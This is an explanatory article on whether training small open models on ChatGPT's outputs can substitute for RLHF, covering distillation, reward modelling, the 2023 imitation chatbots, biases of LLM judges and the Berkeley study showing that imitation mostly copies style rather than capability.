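# Can cheap imitation of a stronger model replace training with human feedback?

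## Imitation, distillation and human feedback: the basic procedures

Model imitation means training one language model on answers written by another, usually stronger, model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a more expensive way to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. Within months, other groups were training small open models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, on answers from OpenAI's systems, and some reported results close to ChatGPT's. If imitation works, a developer can gain the benefits of human feedback from a competitor's model without collecting that feedback itself.

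In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training (everything that follows a model's initial training on bulk text), the researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between 1 and 10 dollars or more per prompt, while a judgement from a model costs less than a cent. He adds that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Imitating their models would weaken that advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a company that tunes a freely available model on private data is more exposed to imitation than one whose advantage lies in the underlying model.

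### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer takes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) well from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), compares how two models completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other post-training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences.

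Pretraining text comes from people with different aims and levels of skill, and a developer does not want a model to reproduce all of them equally. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should have some representation of it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore need a way to select the desired behaviour from the much wider range that the base model can produce.

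Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to make that selection. The developer assembles prompts with good answers and continues the next-token training on them, usually counting only the model's errors on the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $t$ of $J$ tokens, SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it. If the example answer continues with "Paris" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39; an update that lifts the probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.69. After thousands of examples the model answers in the format of its training data. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the answers. Hired writers can supply them, and so can another model.

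### Copying text and copying probabilities

An imitation model is a student trained by SFT on text from a teacher that its makers do not own. The team first needs prompts, which it can take from an existing pool, such as sentences from Wikipedia, or have a language model generate from a few examples. For one dataset, Gudibande and colleagues started with ten factual question-and-answer pairs and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 similar ones, showing it five random pairs at a time. The team then usually sends its prompts to the teacher through an API, the interface through which companies sell access to a model, and stores the replies. It can also skip the API and collect ChatGPT conversations, which many users post on public websites. Finally, the team runs ordinary SFT on the student, using the teacher's replies in place of human-written answers.

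The range of the prompts limits how much of the teacher's behavior the team can hope to copy. Local imitation aims at a single task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets, while broad imitation aims at everything the teacher does, so the student must also respond as the teacher would to requests outside the training data.

People now use "distillation" for any training of a student on a teacher's output. In its older, narrower sense, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, which an API typically hides. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In their example, an image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a many times smaller chance of being a carrot. The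 label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information.

Probabilities so close to zero have almost no effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues added a temperature $T$ to the function that turns a network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is usually 1. A higher value raises every ratio between two probabilities to the power $1/T$, which flattens the distribution. In their example, the large network gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, the 3 has about half the weight of the 2 and the 7 has a little over a third, so the student can learn from both.

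On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained without its help made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then tried removing every 3 from the transfer data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one bias term, though they chose the correction by its effect on that same test. Since the student had never seen a 3, it learned about them from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

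Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to machine translation, and their two versions show exactly where imitation fits. Word-level distillation applies Hinton's method at each position of a sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{word}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k \in V} q(t_j = k \mid x, t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid x, t_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's probability, $p$ is the student's, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary $V$. Sequence-level distillation tries to match the teacher's probabilities over complete sentences. There are too many possible sentences to sum over, so Kim and Rush use only the best output $\hat{y}$ found by a search through the teacher's likely translations. The loss then reduces to $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss on text the teacher generated. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that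 the method can be treated as a form of data augmentation, because it needs source sentences but no human translations of them.

Imitation through an API is this second procedure, carried out by someone who sees the teacher's text but not its probabilities. A student can still do well without them. The single output that Kim and Rush used held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, but their sequence-level students beat the word-level ones on English to German and roughly equalled them on Thai to English. However, translation is only one task, and Kim and Rush had the teacher's own training sentences. Gudibande and colleagues point out that people who distil normally know the teacher's training data and architecture, which an imitator does not.

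### Training with human feedback

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts, called demonstrations. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

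Contractors next ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from the SFT model, for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs, each marked with which answer is better, are called preference data. At Lambert's estimate of 1 to 10 dollars a prompt, a set of this size would cost 33,000 to 330,000 dollars. Even at that cost the labels are noisy, since two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

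The team then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Contractors never supplied such numbers, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

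Suppose the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability that the person prefers the first answer is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. Here that loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

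Reinforcement learning follows, on about 31,000 further prompts that need no human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its basic form the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

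where $\pi$ is the model in training, $D$ the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the SFT model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the new model writes, and $\beta$ sets its price. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become four times as likely as it was under the SFT model costs 0.14 points of reward. The new model will therefore move towards that answer only if the score repays the cost.

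Without the penalty, the procedure tends to go wrong because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and far outside that range its scores no longer match what people like. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the model could end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

SFT raises the probability of particular tokens in a particular answer, whereas RLHF, as Lambert describes it, works on whole responses and also teaches the model which responses to avoid. An imitator's dataset of ChatGPT replies contains no rejected answers.

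Two variants recur in the debate about copying. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains directly on preference pairs to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the starting model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the training procedure but takes preferences from a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model judged which answers were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful.

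### Two gaps between an imitation model and ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT at launch as the product of InstructGPT's methods applied to a model from the GPT-3.5 series. The well-known imitations of 2023 used SFT, mostly on LLaMA, a weaker base model from Meta. ChatGPT therefore differed from its imitators in both its stronger base model and its training with human feedback.

The distance between the models similarly has two parts. The capability gap is the difference in what they know and can solve, and the behaviour gap is the difference in how well they follow instructions, present their answers and refuse requests. A student that explains a theorem in tidy paragraphs but makes an error in every step has closed much of the behaviour gap and little of the capability gap.

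The capability gap corresponds only roughly to the base model, and the behaviour gap only roughly to human feedback. Lambert holds that the base model sets most of a finished model's potential, but he also reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining alone. SFT by itself also changes behaviour a great deal.

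For this reason, comparing ChatGPT with a LLaMA-based imitation cannot measure what human feedback contributed. If ChatGPT scores 70 on some test and the imitation scores 50, the 20-point gap might come entirely from pretraining, or partly from RLHF. A tie would not settle the question either, because the imitation learned from answers that RLHF had already shaped, so the contractors' preferences influenced it indirectly. Its success would show that a developer can benefit from human feedback someone else collected, not that nobody needs to collect it.

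A fair test compares two otherwise similar models with the same base model, only one of which has had preference training. Ouyang and colleagues ran such a comparison on GPT-3, and their labelers favoured the model with preference training.

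## The imitation models of 2023 and the claim that they matched ChatGPT

In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and within about a week someone leaked the trained parameters to the public. LLaMA was strong for its size, but nobody had yet tuned it to follow instructions. By early April, groups at Stanford and Berkeley and the company Nomic AI had each turned it into a chatbot by training it on text from OpenAI's models.

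### How the teams built them

Their method for getting prompts came from *Self-Instruct*, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had developed a few months earlier to get a large and varied set of instructions without paying people to write it. The team and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example. A program then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six human-written and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and had it produce more. GPT-3 also generated an input and an answer for each new instruction. The program threw out instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, which left 52,445. When one of the team checked 200 of the instructions with an example for each, 58% of the answers were acceptable and only 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

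Wang, Kordi and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on this output. On 119 unseen language tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of OpenAI's text-davinci-001. GPT-3 could not have picked up knowledge from a teacher, because no stronger model took part. After the tuning it did the task, where before it had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. The near-tie is not evidence about RLHF, however, because OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The team also had the newer text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, and a GPT-3 trained on the rewritten set did 10% better in human ratings.

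Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, simplified the Self-Instruct procedure, used text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples from the same 175 seed tasks, and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. *Self-Instruct* mentions PPO among the methods behind OpenAI's newer models, so human feedback probably influenced Alpaca indirectly, through its teacher's answers. Five students on the team then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the team warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

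Alpaca's prompts were synthetic and its answers short, like those of text-davinci-003. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, built Vicuna by training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that real users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. These conversations ran over several turns, so the group raised the maximum length of a training example from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. Its launch post, *Vicuna* (2023), described the resulting answers as more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's.

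Two other models followed the same plan with different data. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) combined about 30,000 ShareGPT examples with other public datasets, some of which contained human preferences. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) collected about a million answers in a week from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model OpenAI sold through its API, and kept 437,605 after removing refusals and some other answers.

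### What the prices left out

The reported costs were very low. Alpaca's data cost less than 500 dollars and its training less than 100. Vicuna's training cost about 300 dollars, and its data was free because ChatGPT users had already produced it. Koala's training cost less than 100 dollars. GPT4All's final run also cost about 100 dollars, but Anand and colleagues disclosed that the work leading up to it had cost around 800 dollars in computing and 500 in API fees.

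None of the four budgets includes the cost of pretraining LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. LMSYS put the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version at 135,000 GPU-hours. Vicuna's tuning used eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours, about 700 times less. At the hourly price implied by Vicuna's 300 dollars, LLaMA's pretraining would have cost about 210,000 dollars. This estimate uses a discounted rate for machines that the provider can interrupt, and it omits the cost of Meta's staff and any failed runs.

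OpenAI had paid for the teacher's pretraining and human feedback, so the 300 dollars is a fair price only for using existing answers to give an existing base model a ChatGPT-like style.

### The 90% figure

LMSYS announced Vicuna as a chatbot with "90%* ChatGPT quality", and the asterisk led to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that included roleplay, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems (rough numerical estimates). For each question, GPT-4 received Vicuna's answer next to another chatbot's and scored both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's total was 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

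A ratio of ratings is hard to interpret as a share of quality, because nobody knows what a model of zero quality would score. The same post gives untuned LLaMA-13B 513 points, which is 74% of ChatGPT's total, although LLaMA was barely usable as an assistant. Vicuna closed 69% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT (125 of 180 points), which is still a large gain for 300 dollars.

The totals were also less stable than this calculation implies. Vicuna's total was 704 when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca, 694 against LLaMA, 655.5 against Google's Bard and 638 against ChatGPT. The questions were the same each time, but Vicuna's total varied by as much as 66 points depending on the opponent, more than the 55 that separated it from ChatGPT. GPT-4 was evidently grading each answer relative to the one it was paired with. Vicuna also looks weaker on a count of questions than on the ratio of totals. GPT-4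 rated its answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%.

### How the claim spread

Much of the coverage was about price. Futurism presented Alpaca as a $600 clone that showed how easily others could replicate OpenAI's software. Some of the coverage was careful. The Decoder reported in its headline on Vicuna that GPT-4 liked the chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT, and its article repeated the "non-scientific" warning twice.

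The claim reached its largest audience through a leaked internal Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in May 2023, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and stated that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, posted the same day as the memo, called it the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while.

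Sernau argued that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected many quick improvements to outweigh the advantage of size, because anyone could tune a small model in a day. He also wrote that the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", but his evidence was weaker than this claim. He himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. For a comparison judged by human raters he relied on Koala, and he claimed in the heading that real people couldn't tell a 13-billion-parameter open model from ChatGPT.

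Geng and colleagues asked about 100 crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers, and Koala beat or tied ChatGPT in just over half of the comparisons. This figure counts every tie in Koala's favor, so it would hold even if ChatGPT had won 48% of the comparisons and Koala 27%, with the rest tied. The team also removed coding questions because it couldn't rely on crowdworkers to check the answers. This excluded a kind of question on which a weaker model is easiest to detect.

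Koala also encouraged the view that developers might not need RLHF. Geng and colleagues trained one version only on data built around ChatGPT's answers and another with public data added, including more than 250,000 examples of human preferences. The second version did slightly worse, and they suggested that a developer might build a good assistant entirely from a stronger model's output if the prompts resembled what users would ask. LIMA, which Meta published that May with only 1,000 training examples, strengthened the impression that RLHF might be unnecessary.

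The Koala team didn't try RLHF, though. They used the preference data in ordinary supervised training, with a label marking each answer as helpful or unhelpful, and used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Even the version trained without that data learned indirectly from human feedback, through ChatGPT's answers. Sernau didn't dismiss RLHF either, and praised Open Assistant, a volunteer project, in the memo for publishing human ratings that would make RLHF cheap for small teams. In the 2024 lecture *Aligning open language models*, Lambert judged that RLHF seemed necessary but not sufficient for ChatGPT.

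### Biases in the judge

LMSYS put both answers into one prompt, so their order may have affected GPT-4's verdict. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran the Vicuna comparison in both orders. GPT-4 picked Vicuna over ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The verdict changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions, even though the prompt told GPT-4 to ignore the order. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, the verdict changed on only four. GPT-4 was thus less consistent when judging models close in quality, as Vicuna and ChatGPT were claimed to be, than when judging models far apart.

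Three of the authors also labelled the 80 pairs by hand as wins, ties or losses. GPT-4 agreed with their majority label 52.7% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with it 71.7% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own label counted toward the majority. GPT-4's agreement rose to 62.5% when it explained its reasons before scoring and the team averaged several runs in both orders. When people also labelled the 20% of cases where the runs disagreed most, agreement reached 73.8%.

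The Vicuna team also tested its own method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). To test whether the judges preferred longer answers, the team took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list in front, which made them longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The padding was crude, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is unbiased when the extra length looks like useful detail.

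*InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the judgements that Zheng and colleagues released and found that both GPT-4 and human experts chose longer answers much more often than shorter ones. Longer answers can be better, but if the preference is partly a bias, replacing GPT-4 with people would not remove it.

There was less evidence that judges favour their own style. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to settle the question. The concern applies only indirectly to Vicuna, because GPT-4 was judging a model trained to write like another OpenAI model.

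A more serious problem was that GPT-4 often missed wrong answers when it acted as a judge. When Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and then saw its solution while judging. Without such a reference, GPT-4 might penalize an imitation model only slightly for a wrong answer that was well presented.

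### Vicuna on MT-Bench and in Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues replaced the original 80 questions with 80 of their own, called MT-Bench. Each has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite a travel post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers separately, out of 10, instead of comparing two answers, which removes the effect of order. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that needs no judge. The scores below are from mid-2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5.

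| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 48.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 |

Vicuna's MT-Bench score is 80% of GPT-3.5's, compared with the 92% reported in its launch post. Vicuna closed 71% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, but only 22% of the gap on MMLU. MT-Bench scores depend strongly on behaviour and MMLU scores mostly on capability, so the two percentages roughly indicate how much of GPT-3.5's behaviour and capability Vicuna had gained through imitation.

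The difference also appears within MT-Bench. In the humanities, Vicuna's average win rate against the other models was 47.5%, not far below GPT-3.5's 53.8%. In mathematics, Vicuna's win rate was 18.0% and GPT-3.5's was 63.8%. Someone who tried both chatbots on history questions could reasonably have thought them similar.

A smaller experiment shows that a model can learn ChatGPT's style from little data. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 3,000 selected conversations and, separately, on the full set, which was about 77 times larger. GPT-4 rated the two versions almost equally on MT-Bench, at 5.95 for the smaller set and 6.00 for the full one. The extra conversations did raise the MMLU score from 37.3 to 47.1, compared with 35.2 for LLaMA itself, so imitation can improve capability somewhat. The gain doesn't appear on every test, however. On the seven reasoning tests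 that Anand and colleagues used, Vicuna-13B averaged 63.1 and LLaMA-13B 63.0, while text-davinci-003 averaged 75.7.

Chatbot Arena, the group's other test, collects votes from the public. A visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and votes on their answers before learning which models they were. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. In a sample of 3,000 votes on models including Vicuna, Koala, Alpaca and OpenAI's, GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 87% of the time when neither called a tie. The win rates based on GPT-4's judgments closely followed those based on the public's votes.

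That is far higher than the 52.7% agreement in the rerun of the Vicuna test, but the two numbers measure different things. Agreement in the Arena sample falls to 64% when ties are counted. The sample also includes many pairs of unequal models, and on MT-Bench GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Measuring agreement with voters also can't detect mistakes that the voters miss. Lambert rated the Arena the most reliable of the popular evaluations, but noted that nobody controls or knows who its users are and what they ask.

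### Corrections, and trust in LLM judges today

AlpacaEval, another benchmark from June 2023, used a judge to compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. By September, a tuned open model, Xwin-LM 70B, had scored above GPT-4 on it. AlpacaEval's second version compared models with GPT-4 and added a length penalty, which Lambert called a decent correction but not a long-term solution.

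One can build such a correction into the Bradley-Terry formula by adding the difference in length, $\ell_1 - \ell_2$, times a weight $\gamma$ estimated from the votes:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2 + \gamma(\ell_1 - \ell_2))}}$$

If 200 extra words are worth 0.5 on this scale, an answer with 200 more words than an equally good one wins 62% of the time. The formula attributes the wins above 50% to length, so the two scores stay equal. Chatbot Arena's later style control extends this adjustment to formatting, such as headings and lists. However, a model whose answers are longer because they contain more also loses credit it deserved.

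*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the effect of answer order as relatively simple to fix by rearranging the answers. In 2026 developers still use LLM judges widely, but with more precautions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) accepts them as a calibrated screening tool for some settings and finds them better at comparing two answers than at grading one. It puts the preference for longer answers at 10 to 20% and the preference for a judge's own model family at 10 to 25%, and recommends using a judge from a different family. It also warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, which is a particular hazard with imitation models. Geng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that small models pick up the confidence of larger ones before their accuracy.

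Newer judges still have these problems. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that length biased them even more than order did, and that they tended to favour their own answers. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference for length also differs between model families, so a correction tuned for one company's judge may not work for another's.

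## What benchmarks showed: the Berkeley study of ChatGPT imitations

In May 2023, less than two months after releasing Koala, its seven Berkeley creators and an eighth researcher, Charlie Snell, published a much less hopeful account of imitation. They called it a false promise and judged that open models could match ChatGPT only with an "unwieldy amount" of imitation data or a better base model. For the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), they softened the abstract and added tests of arithmetic and summarization. They now granted that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions, but still held that more imitation would not close the gap with ChatGPT.

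The Berkeley team varied the amount of imitation data and the base model separately, and measured the results with both human raters and benchmarks. The launch posts that spring had each described only one or two finished models.

### Design

The team tuned three base models: OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

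For broad imitation, the team built a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix from conversations that were already public. About 50,000 came from ShareGPT, after the team removed duplicates and conversations flagged as non-English. Another 27,000 answers came from HC3, a research collection that pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and 10,000 came from ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers. The requests were varied. Each request's overlap with the most similar other request in the set averaged 8% on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions, an older collection of language tasks.

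Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The team excluded coding prompts, as it had with Koala, and prompts that closely resembled a training example. Workers saw each prompt with two unlabelled answers in random order and chose the better one or called a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The ratings cost about $5,000, more than ten times what LMSYS had paid to train Vicuna.

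The team used four benchmarks to test what the raters could not check. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam, and Natural Questions tests knowledge of facts about people, places and things with Wikipedia entries. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which a computer runs against tests. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. For all but HumanEval, the prompt included a few worked examples to show an untuned base model what kind of answer was expected.

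### Stable ratings and stagnant scores

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it does not show that raters usually preferred the imitation. GPT-4, judging the same prompts, favoured ChatGPT slightly more often but showed the same trends. The result surprised the team because untuned LLaMA often failed to do what the prompt asked.

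The ratings levelled off early and stayed roughly flat as the team added data, up to 150 million tokens. On the four benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter imitation model scored close to untuned LLaMA or below it, however much data it was trained on.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a small dataset could not have supplied what LLaMA lacked. LLaMA-13B was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as in the largest imitation set. They also say that imitation helps only on tasks that the data covers well. That explanation fits Natural Questions better than HumanEval, because about 16% of the ShareGPT requests in a small sample that the team sorted by hand concerned coding, which evidently was not enough to teach a model to program.

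Larger base models did bring steady gains in both ratings and benchmark scores. The smallest model, GPT-2, is weak evidence because it differs from LLaMA in pretraining as well as size. The two LLaMA models are a cleaner comparison. After the same broad imitation training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 10 on Natural Questions and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 15.

### Copying everything and copying one task

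The team also tried local imitation on two tasks. For Natural Questions, the team used the 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT generated. For summarization, the team had ChatGPT summarize 200,000 passages from a dataset of online posts, trained LLaMA on the summaries, and tested the resulting model on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summarization score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

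The distance between the base model and ChatGPT gives these scores a scale. If $s$ stands for a score, the share of the gap that a student closes is

$$\frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{ChatGPT}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

On Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B scores 20 and ChatGPT scores 31, a gap of 11 points. Local imitation raises LLaMA-13B's score to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points. Broad imitation lowers it to 15, widening the gap by 5. The table gives the same calculation for both tasks and both model sizes.

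| Model | Natural Questions | Gap closed | CNN summaries | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | | 22.1 | |
| with broad imitation | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| with local imitation | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | | 27.3 | |
| with broad imitation | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| with local imitation | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | 39.9 | |

Local imitation did better than broad imitation in every case, and on Natural Questions it needed far less data. With local training, the 7-billion-parameter student beat the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on both tasks. Improving the base model may be the best way to improve an assistant in general, as Gudibande and colleagues conclude, but a developer who needs only one task can get further with a few thousand well-chosen examples.

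The summarization results do not fit the study's claim that broad imitation improved no benchmark. The team calls these gains slight, yet the 7-billion-parameter student closed over a third of the gap to ChatGPT and came within half a point of the student trained on summaries. Some of the gain probably comes from getting the length and general vocabulary right. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, is harder to raise that way, and on it broad imitation moved LLaMA-13B only from 11.62 to 11.90. ChatGPT scored 16.95, so broad imitation closed 5% of the gap instead of 27%, while local imitation still closed 33%.

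Answer format also makes the losses on Natural Questions harder to interpret. The prompt asks for one or two words, and the scorer accepts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference. A student that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can therefore lose points on questions it could answer. The team suspects a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The local student had practised the short format that the test requires, and its 6,000 generated pairs cannot have contained most of the answers. Some of its 7-point gain must therefore come from better use of what LLaMA already knew, though the study does not separate this from gains due to new knowledge.

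### Why the raters missed it

The team measured how closely the students' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the team also compared each ChatGPT answer with a second one to get a rough upper limit on the resemblance a student could reach.

| Feature | LLaMA | 20M tokens of imitation | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
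| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The most heavily trained student closed 97% of the gap with ChatGPT in its use of lists and all of it in tone, but only 77% in word overlap, the one feature in the table that depends much on content. Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens, by which point tone had reached ChatGPT's level and length and vocabulary were most of the way there. This may be why the ratings levelled off so soon, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the use of lists kept rising well after that without visibly affecting the ratings.

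One of the team's examples shows how an answer can match ChatGPT's form and still fail. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a model's choices according to the total reward that followed them, and because that total varies a lot by chance, learning is unstable. An actor-critic method adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and evaluates each choice against that estimate. ChatGPT's answer named the critic and correctly explained that it reduces this variation.

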